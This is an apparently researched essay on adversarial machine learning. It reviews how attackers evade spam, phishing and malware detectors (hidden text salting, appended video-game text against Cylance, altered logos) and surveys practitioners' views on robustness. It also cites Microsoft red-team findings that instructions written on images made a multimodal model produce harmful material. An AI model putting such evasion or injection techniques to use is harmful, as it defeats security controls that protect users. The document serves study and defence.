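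None of these tests measures time-to-bypass, because the malware was written before the detector existed. Malware writers in 2024 were trying to get past the products on sale in 2024, so catching their files today shows only that a model can handle attacks on its predecessors. For detectors in real use, the only support for the claim about time-to-bypass is therefore testimony from practitioners, who do not name a product or give a number of days.

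## What attackers do to deployed systems

Evasion is a real threat to deployed systems, but few of the known attacks stay within a small perturbation budget. Researchers set limits on what the attacker may change in laboratory experiments, and criminals don't have to follow them. They get past spam filters and phishing detectors mostly with simple tricks that they find by guesswork.

### Ordinary words in spam

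Many early spam filters worked by multiplying odds. Suppose a filter starts by treating a message as equally likely to be spam or harmless, then finds three words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. The odds of spam become 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. If the spammer adds nine words that are each three times as common in ordinary mail, the filter divides the odds by three nine times, or by 19,683 in all. The odds fall to about 0.4 to 1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. (Adding up word weights is the same calculation done with logarithms.)

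Words picked at random from a dictionary help much less, because a word equally common in both kinds of mail doesn't change the odds. The spammer needs words typical of the recipient's own mail. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that a second learning filter could find these words by learning which additions got messages past the first filter. This automated attack on a learned model came years before the research on images began to grow quickly.

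An ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of features that change, would cover the nine added words. But a spammer can add a tenth word with almost no effort, or even a thousandth if the recipient can't see it. Spammers still add hidden text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails between April and July that promised gift cards or reward points and hid large amounts of harmless text from the reader. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, describes this as an old trick that attackers now use against a new generation of AI-based filters. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on more than a year of data from March 2024 onwards, reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail.

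Barracuda, which sells email security, recommends analysing what the recipient sees as well as the raw source of the message. Hidden words have no effect on a filter that never reads them, so its owner doesn't have to harden the model against them. In the notation of the standard definition, this makes A(x) smaller. If Talos is right that legitimate senders rarely hide text, a filter can also treat hidden text as a warning sign.

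### Game text in malware

Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry, relied on a machine-learning model to detect malware. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass it. Its researchers had reverse-engineered the product and found that the model had an unusual bias towards rating a particular video game harmless. When they added text from the game's files to the end of malicious programs, the model rated most of them harmless too. The computer never runs the added text, so the malware still worked. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and said it was releasing a fix.

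Like Graham-Cumming, the researchers left the harmful part unchanged and added harmless material, and they didn't have to keep the addition small. They found the weakness by studying the product, without calculating the smallest change that would fool it.

Malware writers appear to prefer simple additions too. According to a post on AI Village's blog, two tricks became more common after researchers published EMBER, a paper and public dataset on malware detection. Malware writers listed harmless functions that the program never uses, or packed the program, which makes its contents hard to read. The blogger thinks that malware made with academic methods probably exists but is rare, because manual tricks are so much easier. If so, criminals learn from the research what detectors look at, but rarely use its optimisation methods.

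### Phishing pages that confused a detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best field study. A gradient shows an attacker which way to shift each pixel, and PGD depends on it. The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a security company's detector, which checks screenshots of web pages for copied logos, login forms and other signs of phishing.

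The study covered the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The phishing detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave 9,174 of them scores too uncertain for an automatic decision, which left them for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were merely unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

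The most common tricks on the 100 pages were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some phishers left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13), and one misspelled "password". Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

Few of these changes stay within the small limit that researchers usually set, which is 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel. Removing a logo alters most of its pixels by far more than that. Often there is no original to compare against, because the phisher builds a new page to look like a bank's. The page has to convince the bank's customers, but many phishers don't try very hard. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of pages that had slipped past a commercial detector and found most of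 them crude. They showed a selection to 126 people who didn't know the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as fakes.

Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone used gradients to make the 100 pages, but they don't claim to know, because an attacker could produce the same blurred logo by guessing or by calculation. The slides for a 2023 talk by Apruzzese and colleagues conclude, on whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The researchers also examined only pages with uncertain scores, so the analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently rated harmless, which is what a really good gradient attack would produce.

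They also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Contestants could change as much of a page's code as they liked, provided it looked the same in a browser. Four teams got every page past every detector. Their changes, like hidden text in spam, were invisible to a person but large by any count of words or characters. This weakens the case for using a small distance as a stand-in for "looks the same".

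The competition ranked teams with perfect scores by their number of queries, or how many times they had submitted a page to the detectors. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries but took all 42 days. The person who came third used 608 and finished in 12 days. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack requires, and by that measure the winners' attack required less effort, even though it took 30 days longer.

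### Attacks that depended on access

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes the Cylance bypass and four cases that Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) review in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. The four cases involve Proofpoint's email filter, Kaspersky's malware detector, the face recognition company Clearview AI, and a face recognition check in China's tax system.

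| Case | What changed | Small budget? | Who found or used the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters, 2003–04 | Ordinary words added | Only if the spammer adds few words | Spammers, and Graham-Cumming in a demonstration |
| Cylance, 2019 | Text from a game added | Not necessary | Researchers who took the product apart |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Names and logos altered, blurred, cropped or missing | Mostly not | Phishers |
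| Proofpoint | Content of emails | Possible, but not necessary | Researchers, with the help of scores that Proofpoint left in email headers |
| Kaspersky | Malicious files | Possible, but not necessary | The company's own testers |
| Clearview AI | Nothing | Does not apply | Researchers who found source code and credentials on a badly configured server |
| Chinese tax system, 2018 | Deepfake in place of the camera's picture | No | Two fraudsters, who issued fake tax invoices |

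Eykholt and colleagues review four cases and describe the only one carried out by criminals, the tax fraud, as closer to brute force than to a refined attack. The researchers who attacked Proofpoint and the testers at Kaspersky used academic methods. Both groups collected the target model's answers to many inputs, trained a copy on those answers, and used the copy to find changes that would fool the original.

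Eykholt and colleagues point out that the attackers in these cases could query a model as often as they liked, or could have done so with leaked files. They tested how easy such querying is to detect by attacking two image classifiers, one ordinary and one hardened, while a monitor compared each query with the previous 50. The monitor detected PGD attacks before they succeeded in 59 of 100 trials on the ordinary model and 93 of 100 on the hardened one. Small changes make an attack easier to detect because each query is almost identical to the one before. Hardening helped because it made the attacker send more queries. Without a monitor, an attack took about 21 queries on average against the hardened model and 7 against the ordinary one. An attacker who sent 35 unrelated pictures between attempts did better, but still succeeded before being detected in only 25 of 100 trials against the hardened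 model.

This result counts against the AI Village commenter's suggestion that hardening shortens time-to-bypass, at least for images. But the hardened model's clean accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary model, and few security companies could accept that loss.

Facebook also makes probing difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company Meta, describe four layers of defence against spam. Facebook looks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then classifies what the user has posted. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they learn little about which words or pixels to change. Most research papers on evasion deal only with models like the one in the last layer. This is one reason *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends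 managing much of the risk outside the model. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) predicts that attackers will get into most machine learning systems through ordinary insecure software, as happened at Clearview.

### The search for an attacker who must be subtle

Attackers might still have to make small changes in some situation that these cases don't cover. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service in which the attacker would fail if a person could tell the altered input from the original. They found no compelling example. The group included established researchers in the field, such as Ian Goodfellow, who had helped develop the fast gradient sign method.

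They sorted attackers by what each must preserve:

- *No visible difference.* The attacker receives an input and must not change it noticeably. This is closest to the standard definition with a small budget, and it is the category for which they found no example.
- *The same content.* Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it.
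- *Nothing suspicious.* A person on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that looks like a real face to the guards.
- *A payload.* Spam has to carry its advertisement, and malware has to do its damage.
- *No restriction.* A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything at all.

In many of these situations, subtlety would help the attacker, for example by delaying detection. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make an obvious one, so a defence that stops only subtle changes doesn't stop the attack.

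Gilmer and colleagues then examined the examples that researchers usually give. The most popular is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and the car's designers have to allow for missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow them down. They also found it implausible that malware writers would make only small changes to a randomly chosen malicious file. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed systems.

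Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes nothing and tries one natural input after another until the model makes a mistake. Hardening makes this easier whenever it lowers clean accuracy. With the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, someone trying pictures at random would need about 21 attempts on average before hardening and 8 after it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume any loss of accuracy on ordinary test data makes a system less secure. Their conclusion is the closest match in the academic literature to the commenter's claim that robust models are "often less secure", and they give a mechanism, which the commenter didn't.

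Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and they printed his dissent. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. An undefended network might make few mistakes on natural pictures, yet a single calculated shift will fool it almost every time. He recommended choosing a model based on how often it is likely to be attacked. In an example from his earlier work, one hardened model was better than the undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs. Another hardened model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

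### Is resistance to small changes a minimum requirement?

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, make the main reply to Gilmer and colleagues. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues similarly call resistance to small changes a "minimal requirement" for using a model where security is critical.

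This argument works if the real attacker can make all the small changes that the test allows. Someone who can shift every pixel by 50 brightness levels can also shift it by 8, so a model that fails at 8 must fail at 50. People who upload image files to a website can make all these changes. Malware writers usually can't, because many small changes to a detector's features don't correspond to any working program, as the problem-space experiments showed. Phishers can change any pixel on their pages, but they rarely know enough about the detector to calculate which ones to change. A detector can therefore fail the test and still be hard for its attackers to fool.

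Passing the test also offers little protection against the attacks on record. A detector that withstands a shift of 8 brightness levels may still fail when the logo is missing. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for handwritten digits, which was the best available at the time. When they altered only the background, leaving every digit readable to people, the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, which required no knowledge of the network, they drew a line across each picture at random. Half of the time, they caused an error within six tries.

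*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) is the strongest evidence on the other side, because it concerns a widely used product. Gmail uses a learned model to identify each attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers could usually make the model send it to the wrong scanner. Google evidently thought the weakness worth fixing, and has since deployed a more resistant version. Because attackers can set a file's bytes exactly and practise on a copy of this public model, it is sensible to test its security against changes to a limited number of bytes.

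The researchers who attacked Gmail's model used gradients, and they anticipate the objection that criminals don't. They assume that a criminal could instead make random changes and keep those that worked best. That is plausible for a public model, but less so for software that watches a company's network for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see inside such a system or send it test queries, and that its features constrain one another. The most practical attacks there are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model, and defences against gradient attacks take substantial resources but provide little benefit.

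For most spam, phishing and malware detectors, then, the replies defend the small-change definition as a research test but not as a security standard. Goodfellow and co-authors proposed it as an easily scored toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the solutions mostly haven't carried over. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which they have, and Dyrmishi and colleagues got mixed results in their experiments.

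Mangal and colleagues are more convincing about the benefits to research. A model that changes its answer because of meaningless noise must be relying on something a person would ignore, and the test exposes this. Methods developed for norm limits also help with other changes, such as rotation, where researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixels. For systems that steer by camera, formal safety analyses suggest that a more robust vision model can make the whole system safer. But Mangal and colleagues concede that researchers have hardly explored whether robust models make larger systems more secure.

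The argument applies only to a small norm budget. The standard definition allows any A(x), and Gilmer and colleagues praise research that bases A(x) on observed attacks. Their example is a spam filter that Sculley and co-authors designed to resist deliberate misspellings. The filter could still make mistakes in the worst case, but it stopped a trick that was common among spammers at the time.

### Red-team reports

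Red teams, which attack their own organisation's products to find weaknesses, have reached similar conclusions about newer systems. In January 2025 Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. One of their eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. The team got a model that accepts pictures to produce harmful material by writing plainly visible instructions on the picture. In another product they exploited an ordinary software flaw, an outdated video-processing component.

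The report is good evidence that simple methods are enough to break many products. It is weaker evidence of what criminals do, because Microsoft's testers had permission, limited time and a choice of targets. They also had no reason to use a difficult method once an easy one had worked.

### What the record leaves out

A successful evasion may leave no trace, since the system has by definition treated the input as harmless. Companies also keep quiet about many of the attacks they do notice. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combines earlier reports with newly collected ones and contains only 32 AI security incidents. Published accounts often omit so much about the company and its application that nobody can tell what the attackers wanted.

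Vendors decide what researchers and the public see. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get their phishing pages, and they refer to the company only as "Sigma". Barracuda has a commercial interest in reporting a large threat to email, as Cylance had in playing down the bypass of its product. A single vendor's figures can also look like several pieces of evidence. Barracuda's figure of one million emails appears in Underhill's article and again in *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, along with the reasons given for calling the event an incident.

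Even a complete record would describe only attackers facing today's defences. Criminals use the easiest method that works, so they might turn to gradient-based attacks if detectors learned to cope with blurred logos and hidden text. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a July 2022 Twitter comment by Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, who thought that calculating an adversarial example was easy compared with building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Language models that write code may well have made such a tool easier to build since then. Berlin wasn't worried because many attacks that were more common already got past detectors, and he asked, "why prioritize this one?" A company could decide to fix those other attacks first without rejecting the academic definition of robustness.

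## What surveys and interviews with practitioners show

Few practitioners defend their models against evasion, but that doesn't by itself show that they have rejected the standard definition of robustness. Some may never have heard of it. Others may know it but lack the time or budget to act on it, or have no way to tell whether anyone is attacking their model. The AI Village commenter was describing people who know the definition and rejected it because they found it counterproductive. Such people exist, but published surveys and interviews include far more practitioners who lacked the knowledge, incentive or means to assess the risk. These studies include hardly any of the people who build malware detectors, whom the commenter mainly had in mind.

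### Many practitioners did not know the subject

The study closest to the commenter's field is *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft. They interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Sometimes one person held both roles. The interviews were about adversarial machine learning, which covers poisoned training data, stolen models and leaks of private data as well as evasion. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of it.

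That figure roughly limits how many of the organisations could have made an informed rejection of the standard definition. Even if all five were cybersecurity organisations, the other five in cybersecurity had no working knowledge of the field that the definition comes from. It is hard to justify "nearly all" from these numbers, although people can dismiss an idea they barely know, and knowledge may have spread by the time the commenter wrote in 2022. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its count of organisations by type adds up to 29, and it reports that 25 out of 28 lacked the right security tools in one place but 22 out of 25 in another, where it explains that three government bodies did not give a satisfactory answer.

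Data scientists outside security knew little more. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic data. The three who had encountered the subject at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence in any detail.

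Some of those who knew about the attacks misunderstood them. One participant's company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet. The participant thought adversarial examples were possible only if someone broke into the company's servers, but an attacker could send altered inputs the same way customers sent theirs.

A 2021 study by Boenisch and co-authors used a questionnaire to score practitioners' awareness of attacks, and the score was low, according to *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study had 72 participants and attributes the low score to practitioners putting functionality before security.

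*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer et al., 2021) is based on interviews with practitioners in healthcare, security, human resources and other fields. Six of 14 reported a background in security. Some participants thought attacks on models were important, while others were unaware of them or unconcerned. Many did not clearly distinguish such attacks from ordinary computer security, so it is doubtful that they had a settled view on a particular technical definition of robustness.

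### No time, no budget and nobody in charge

Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had put a defence in place. Those who knew about the attacks, or learned about them during the interview, gave practical reasons for doing nothing. One said project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. Another, who worked on military intelligence, said a company would need three or four very expensive specialists. This participant was also the only one who remembered being assigned a task that took such attacks into account.

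Often nobody was responsible for defending the model against evasion. Several participants assumed that the security team would protect it, but that team worked separately and might never have discussed the model with them. Clients and managers set the requirements for most projects, and they seldom knew enough to ask for this protection. In these companies, nobody with the authority to decide against hardening a model was ever asked about it.

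Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between interest and action. All 28 organisations said the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware on the company's computers, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, cites six companies as ready to dedicate staff to building robust models. Kumar and colleagues had reported, more broadly, that the six were ready to work on attacks of every kind. The other 22 organisations had not assigned anyone to the subject, but the interviews do not show that they had considered hardening and refused it.

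Many practitioners would have welcomed more robust models if someone else had supplied them. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools and were looking for guidance. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted attack. One customer of a machine learning service said of its providers, "we … expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Mink's participants also said they would look for a ready-made package, though none knew of one. These practitioners had not rejected more robust models, though they might if they learned how hardening a model affects its accuracy.

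### Judging the risk

Other practitioners had considered evasion and concluded that it was not a problem for them. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning in at least 26 countries. About half (49.6%) thought an attack on their machine learning within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely or very likely.

Their experience gave them some grounds for this. Twenty-four of the 139 said someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only three of the descriptions they gave Grosse and colleagues fitted evasion. One was about job seekers gaming a recruitment system. The other two were about self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused those errors on purpose.

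The questionnaire also asked people to explain why each kind of attack was or was not relevant to them. For evasion, the most frequent reasons for calling it irrelevant were:

- outsiders could not get at the data (11 answers);
- the attack did not matter in this application (10);
- no one would plausibly attempt it (7);
- a defence was already in place (4);
- the attack was hard to carry out (3).

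A team that forecasts sales from its own records may well be right that nobody is trying to fool its model, and it can reach that conclusion without judging the definition of robustness. None of these frequent answers is that hardening does more harm than good, but Grosse and colleagues asked about the relevance of attacks rather than the merits of defences, so people with that opinion had little occasion to give it.

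A few answers resemble the commenter's outlook. Three people dismissed model theft because their models were short-lived, much as the commenter calls most models disposable. Another person, asked about the main challenges in securing AI, mentioned "achieving security guarantees while reducing false-positives", which is the malware analyst's dilemma.

The fuller report on the same survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), adds that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is weak evidence against the claim that most practitioners have tried defences and found them counterproductive, since the organisations under most pressure would then probably have given them up. It is weak because "defences" covers much more than hardening, and an organisation under attack may add monitoring and access controls without changing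 its model.

Evasion also ranks low when people compare it with other attacks. Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation to pick the attack that would hurt it most. Poisoned training data got ten votes, stolen models six and adversarial examples two. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says more generally that most research on attacks is about evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft. The commenter was right to sense a distance between researchers' priorities and those of practitioners.

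But a low ranking is reliable only if practitioners have good information about attacks. None of Mink's participants monitored a deployed model for attacks, so they had no good way of knowing whether evasion was rare. Only one had tested a model against attacks before release. The system that Mink's participant thought was safe from outsiders shows how easily someone can underestimate the risk.

### Refusing to lose accuracy

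The commenter rejected robustness because it reduces accuracy, and some practitioners agree. A data analyst in government finance told Mink and colleagues that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt, "not the modelers". Others also found any loss of performance unacceptable, but one participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse. All of these answers were about a hypothetical defence, and none of these people had trained a hardened model and measured the loss.

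The most recent figures come from Kakkad and colleagues' online survey of 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and on a university message board for alumni. About two thirds of the respondents thought that security practices would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. This is evidence that practitioners expect a trade-off, but Kakkad and colleagues asked about security practices of every kind and did not ask whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

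In the same survey, respondents with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that security specialists dismiss the subject, since one or two different answers among the 12 people could have removed the effect.

One machine learning engineer whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed came close to rejecting the standard definition on principle. The engineer did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know its expected performance, how it might fail and the worst possible outcome. The engineer would find little use in a requirement that a model be right on every allowed input, though a measured robust accuracy might be the performance figure they wanted.

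The most fully argued rejection comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris. Raff led the development of MalConv, the malware detector that Lucas and colleagues later hardened, so he is a security modeller who knows the definition. They compare an ordinary model with a hardened one, assuming in hardening's favour that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and every attack on the hardened one fails. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, hardening is worthwhile only if the hardened model is at least 94.05% accurate. The cost of training raises the required accuracy further. They conclude that robustness is "likely counterproductive to most companies", which is nearly the word the commenter used.

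Raff and his co-authors draw their conclusion about companies in general, and by their own arithmetic it is weakest where attacks are common. If 10% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model can be up to 9.5 points less accurate and still break even. They reject hardening as a default because of its cost, but consider it worthwhile for organisations that face frequent or expensive attacks. It could be worthwhile or not for an anti-malware vendor, depending on how much weight the vendor gives to false alarms.

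Konstantin Berlin of Sophos thought other problems were more urgent, while Google replaced its Gmail model with a more resistant one. Informed practitioners therefore disagree, but these cases are far too few to show which view is more common.

### Who is missing from the samples

| Study | Who took part | Builders of malware or spam detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten in cybersecurity | Possible, but not counted separately |
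| *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* | Practitioners in several fields; 6 of 14 with a security background | Possible, but not counted separately |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people from machine learning communities and the researchers' own contacts | At least a few, judging by their answers |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers, nearly all from Upwork | None among the 20 who disclosed their field |
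| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals in security, machine learning or privacy | Not stated |

The commenter's claim is about "security models and data scientists". If that phrase means data scientists in general, the interviews contradict the claim, because many of those interviewed did not know the subject. The commenter may instead have meant people who build detectors for malware, spam or fraud, but the studies provide very little evidence about them.

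This second group is likely to think differently, because attackers regularly get past their models, so they must know about evasion, and because they work under limits on false alarms that few other data scientists face. They may have tried adversarial training and dropped it because false alarms rose, which a survey of sales forecasters would not show. Ten of Kumar's 28 organisations were in cybersecurity, but this is weak evidence about the second group, since a cybersecurity company may buy its detection from someone else and only 2 of the 28 built their machine learning systems from scratch.

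Some respondents to the questionnaire from Grosse and colleagues had relevant experience. One described a new model that was worse than the last one because a badly configured filter had left a single family of malware over-represented. Another had watched users try out different comments to learn what set off the company's abuse and spam models, and then share the results. Grosse and colleagues do not report what either respondent thought of hardening. They also recruited in an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, so their respondents probably knew more about the subject than most practitioners do.

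There appears to be no published survey of machine learning teams at security vendors. The commenter may have accurately reported what colleagues in that small field said to one another. But people tend to discuss such things with colleagues who have similar jobs and problems, so they can easily mistake agreement among those colleagues for agreement across the profession.

The studies are also limited because none of them reports asking participants about the standard definition. Their questions covered attacks, awareness, tools and priorities, so any inference from their results to opinions about the definition is indirect, whether or not it supports the commenter's claim.

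### What others told NIST

Formal comments to NIST can show whether others raised the same objection, but not how common that view is among practitioners, because people choose whether to comment and some have products to sell. Travers, Majumdar and colleagues, the AI security company Adversa AI and the research centre CSET all commented on the second draft of the framework, and none of them objected to the academic definition of robustness. NIST received dozens of comments, so someone else may have objected.

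Several commenters wanted more attention to attackers. Travers wrote that security was "not as present as it should be" in the draft, and that NIST's distinction between robustness and resilience was unclear. He also cited Tramèr and colleagues' work on handwritten digits as an example of trade-offs between the qualities NIST was asking for. He evidently knew that hardening has drawbacks, but still asked for a stronger treatment of security.

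In *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft*, Neelou asked NIST to add comprehensive tests against realistic attacks to Measure 2.7, its entry on security and resilience. Adversa AI puts evasion first in its list of the ten most important AI vulnerabilities. It is a security company that wanted more work on evasion, though it has a commercial interest in such tests. CSET's *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework* welcomed NIST's use of ISO definitions but warned that coupling certain terms could confuse engineers.

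AI Village's 2021 filing to NIST had a different emphasis from the 2022 comment. Travers and colleagues, a group of nine that included people from the security company Rapid7 and Nvidia's AI red team, asked for "a stronger emphasis on machine learning security". They recommended ISO 24029, an international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Like the later commenter, they complained that academic papers often highlight risks of little immediate importance to deployed systems. They proposed that NIST separate present risks from hypothetical ones and estimate how likely the hypothetical ones were.

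Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, answered the same 2021 request in *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They wanted developers to set robustness requirements in advance and then test for them, "adversarial and otherwise". They recommended AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses. The commenter presents quick repair as an alternative to hardening, but the Lincoln Laboratory team suggested further adversarial training, a form of hardening, as one way to recover after an evasion attack.

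Someone can also dislike the academic use of "robustness" and still want protection from attackers. In an earlier filing, Adversa AI proposed using "robustness" for how a system behaves in normal conditions and "security" for how it behaves under attack, which is close to the division the EU later adopted. In 2023, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, urged NIST to broaden its vocabulary from adversarial machine learning to secure AI (*Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards*). Anyone counting rejections of the definition would need to count these arguments about terms separately from the commenter's argument about results.

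More recent filings lean towards adversarial testing, though not the kind that measures robust accuracy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, commenting on a later NIST draft about testing AI, wanted adversarial evaluation in the main text instead of an optional appendix. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* also stresses red-teaming, in which testers work without a perturbation budget.

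Security vendors came closest to the commenter's view in 2026, when NIST asked how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. CrowdStrike and Elastic were among those that wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, rather than relying on the model alone to resist attack, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A company can take that position and still harden its models.

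### What the evidence supports, and a survey that would settle it

The evidence shows at most that the majority of practitioners in the published samples had no specific defence against attacks on their models, mainly because they lacked knowledge, time, clear responsibility or a way to judge the risk. Some refused in principle to give up accuracy, and a few experts with experience of malware consider hardening a poor investment for most organisations. How common that view is among people who build security models is unknown.

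A fairly short survey could find out. It would go to people who had trained or maintained a working detector for malware, spam, phishing or fraud within the past three years, with a limit on the number from any one company. It would explain the standard definition with an example and check that respondents had understood it. Then it would ask: "For the last detector you worked on, did your team consider training it to be right on every alteration an attacker could make within a stated limit?" The possible answers would be:

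- we did not know of this approach;
- we knew of it but never considered it;
- we considered it and decided against it without a trial;
- we tried it and did not deploy it;
- we deployed it and later removed it;
- we deployed it and still use it.

Practitioners who decided against adversarial training or gave it up would choose their main reason from a list that included false alarms, missed malware, training costs and more urgent work. They would also say what limit on the attacker's changes they had in mind, because someone might abandon training on small changes to a detector's features but be content with training on malware that has been edited and still works.

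Only teams that tried hardening and dropped it because the detector got worse would fully match the commenter's description. Teams that decided against it without a trial would also have rejected it, but on weaker grounds. If "nearly all" means more than 90%, about 96 out of 100 randomly chosen respondents would have to fall into one of these two groups to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. The answers would have to be anonymous, since vendors rarely admit to weaknesses in their products and would have even more reason to keep quiet if they had tried hardening and failed.

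## Measuring security by time, cost and response

A security team that doesn't use robust accuracy needs another way to tell whether a model is good enough. AI Village's texts propose judging a model by how long it lasts and how quickly its owner can repair it. Other researchers keep the standard definition but limit attackers by the cost of an alteration, or they assess the whole system around the model.

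### A contract for a model that will fail

*The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, on AI Village's blog, starts from the premise that every model makes mistakes and eventually goes out of date. Dehghanpisheh (2023), in *Spherical Steaks in ML. “Say what?!”*, names its author as Sven Cattell, AI Village's president. Cattell wants the vendor and customer to agree on three things in their contract:

- an efficacy guarantee, which states how often the model may be wrong;
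- a way of measuring whether the model meets the guarantee;
- a time to remediation, which is how long the vendor has to fix a model that falls short.

A contract for a malware detector might allow it to flag 0.01% of harmless files and miss 2% of malware in any month. An outside laboratory would measure these rates, and the vendor would have 48 hours to repair a failure. Cattell says antivirus companies already work much like this. They guarantee limits on false alarms and missed malware and promise response times for critical problems, and organisations such as MITRE test their products.

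Such a guarantee covers attacks in the same way as any other cause of errors, and nobody has to choose a perturbation budget. If a new trick pushes the share of missed spam above the limit, the vendor has to act. But the guarantee applies to an average, so a trick that always works may never breach it. If one malicious file in a thousand uses the trick, the detection rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

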